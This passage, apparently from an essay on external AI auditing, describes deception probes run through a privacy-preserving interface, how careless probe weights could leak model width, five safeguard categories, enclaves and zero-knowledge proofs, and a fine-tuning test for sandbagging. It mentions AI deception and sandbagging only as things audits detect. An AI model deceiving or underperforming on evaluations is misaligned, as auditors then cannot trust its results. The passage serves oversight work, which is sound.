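An auditor could send 1,000 transcripts and receive 1,000 scores without ever seeing the activations. The auditor should include some transcripts known to be honest or deceptive, to check that the probe works.

A careless version of this interface would leak information. If the auditor sets the first weight to 1 and all the others to 0, the score is h(1). Repeating this for each position reveals the whole list and its length, which is the width that Carlini and colleagues recovered through ordinary APIs. The developer could prevent this by rounding the scores, limiting the number of probes, or accepting only probes that its own server has trained on labelled examples, but each restriction makes the tool less flexible.

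Tlaie and Farrell organise the technical safeguards for such a system under five headings. Applied to this example, they would mean roughly the following:

| Safeguard | What it would mean for the deception probe |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The developer can't read the auditor's transcripts |
| Output privacy | The scores don't reveal the weights or activations |
| Input verification | The auditor can confirm that the server is using the model that customers get |
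| Output verification | The auditor can confirm that the scores come from the requested probe |
| Flow governance | Neither side can change the agreed rules alone |

Input privacy would stop a developer from training its next model on the auditor's tests. It would also stop the developer from noticing an evaluator who asked a helpful-only model how to make a weapon, so it suits tests on the public model better than tests on a model with its safeguards removed.

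Some of the technology is still immature. A secure enclave, which is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect, could keep the model and the transcripts private, but Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved must still be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that the server ran the right computation without revealing the weights, but they must become much more efficient before they can handle large models.

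On-site work avoids some of these problems. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered it the best format for deeper evaluations but not yet feasible. METR now has desks at Anthropic but still has no access to the model's architecture.

Developers can offer simpler tools before enclaves or proofs are ready. A developer that already sells fine-tuning could let registered auditors train its newest model on a correct answer, as in the sandbagging game, and give them only the model's scores from before and after training.
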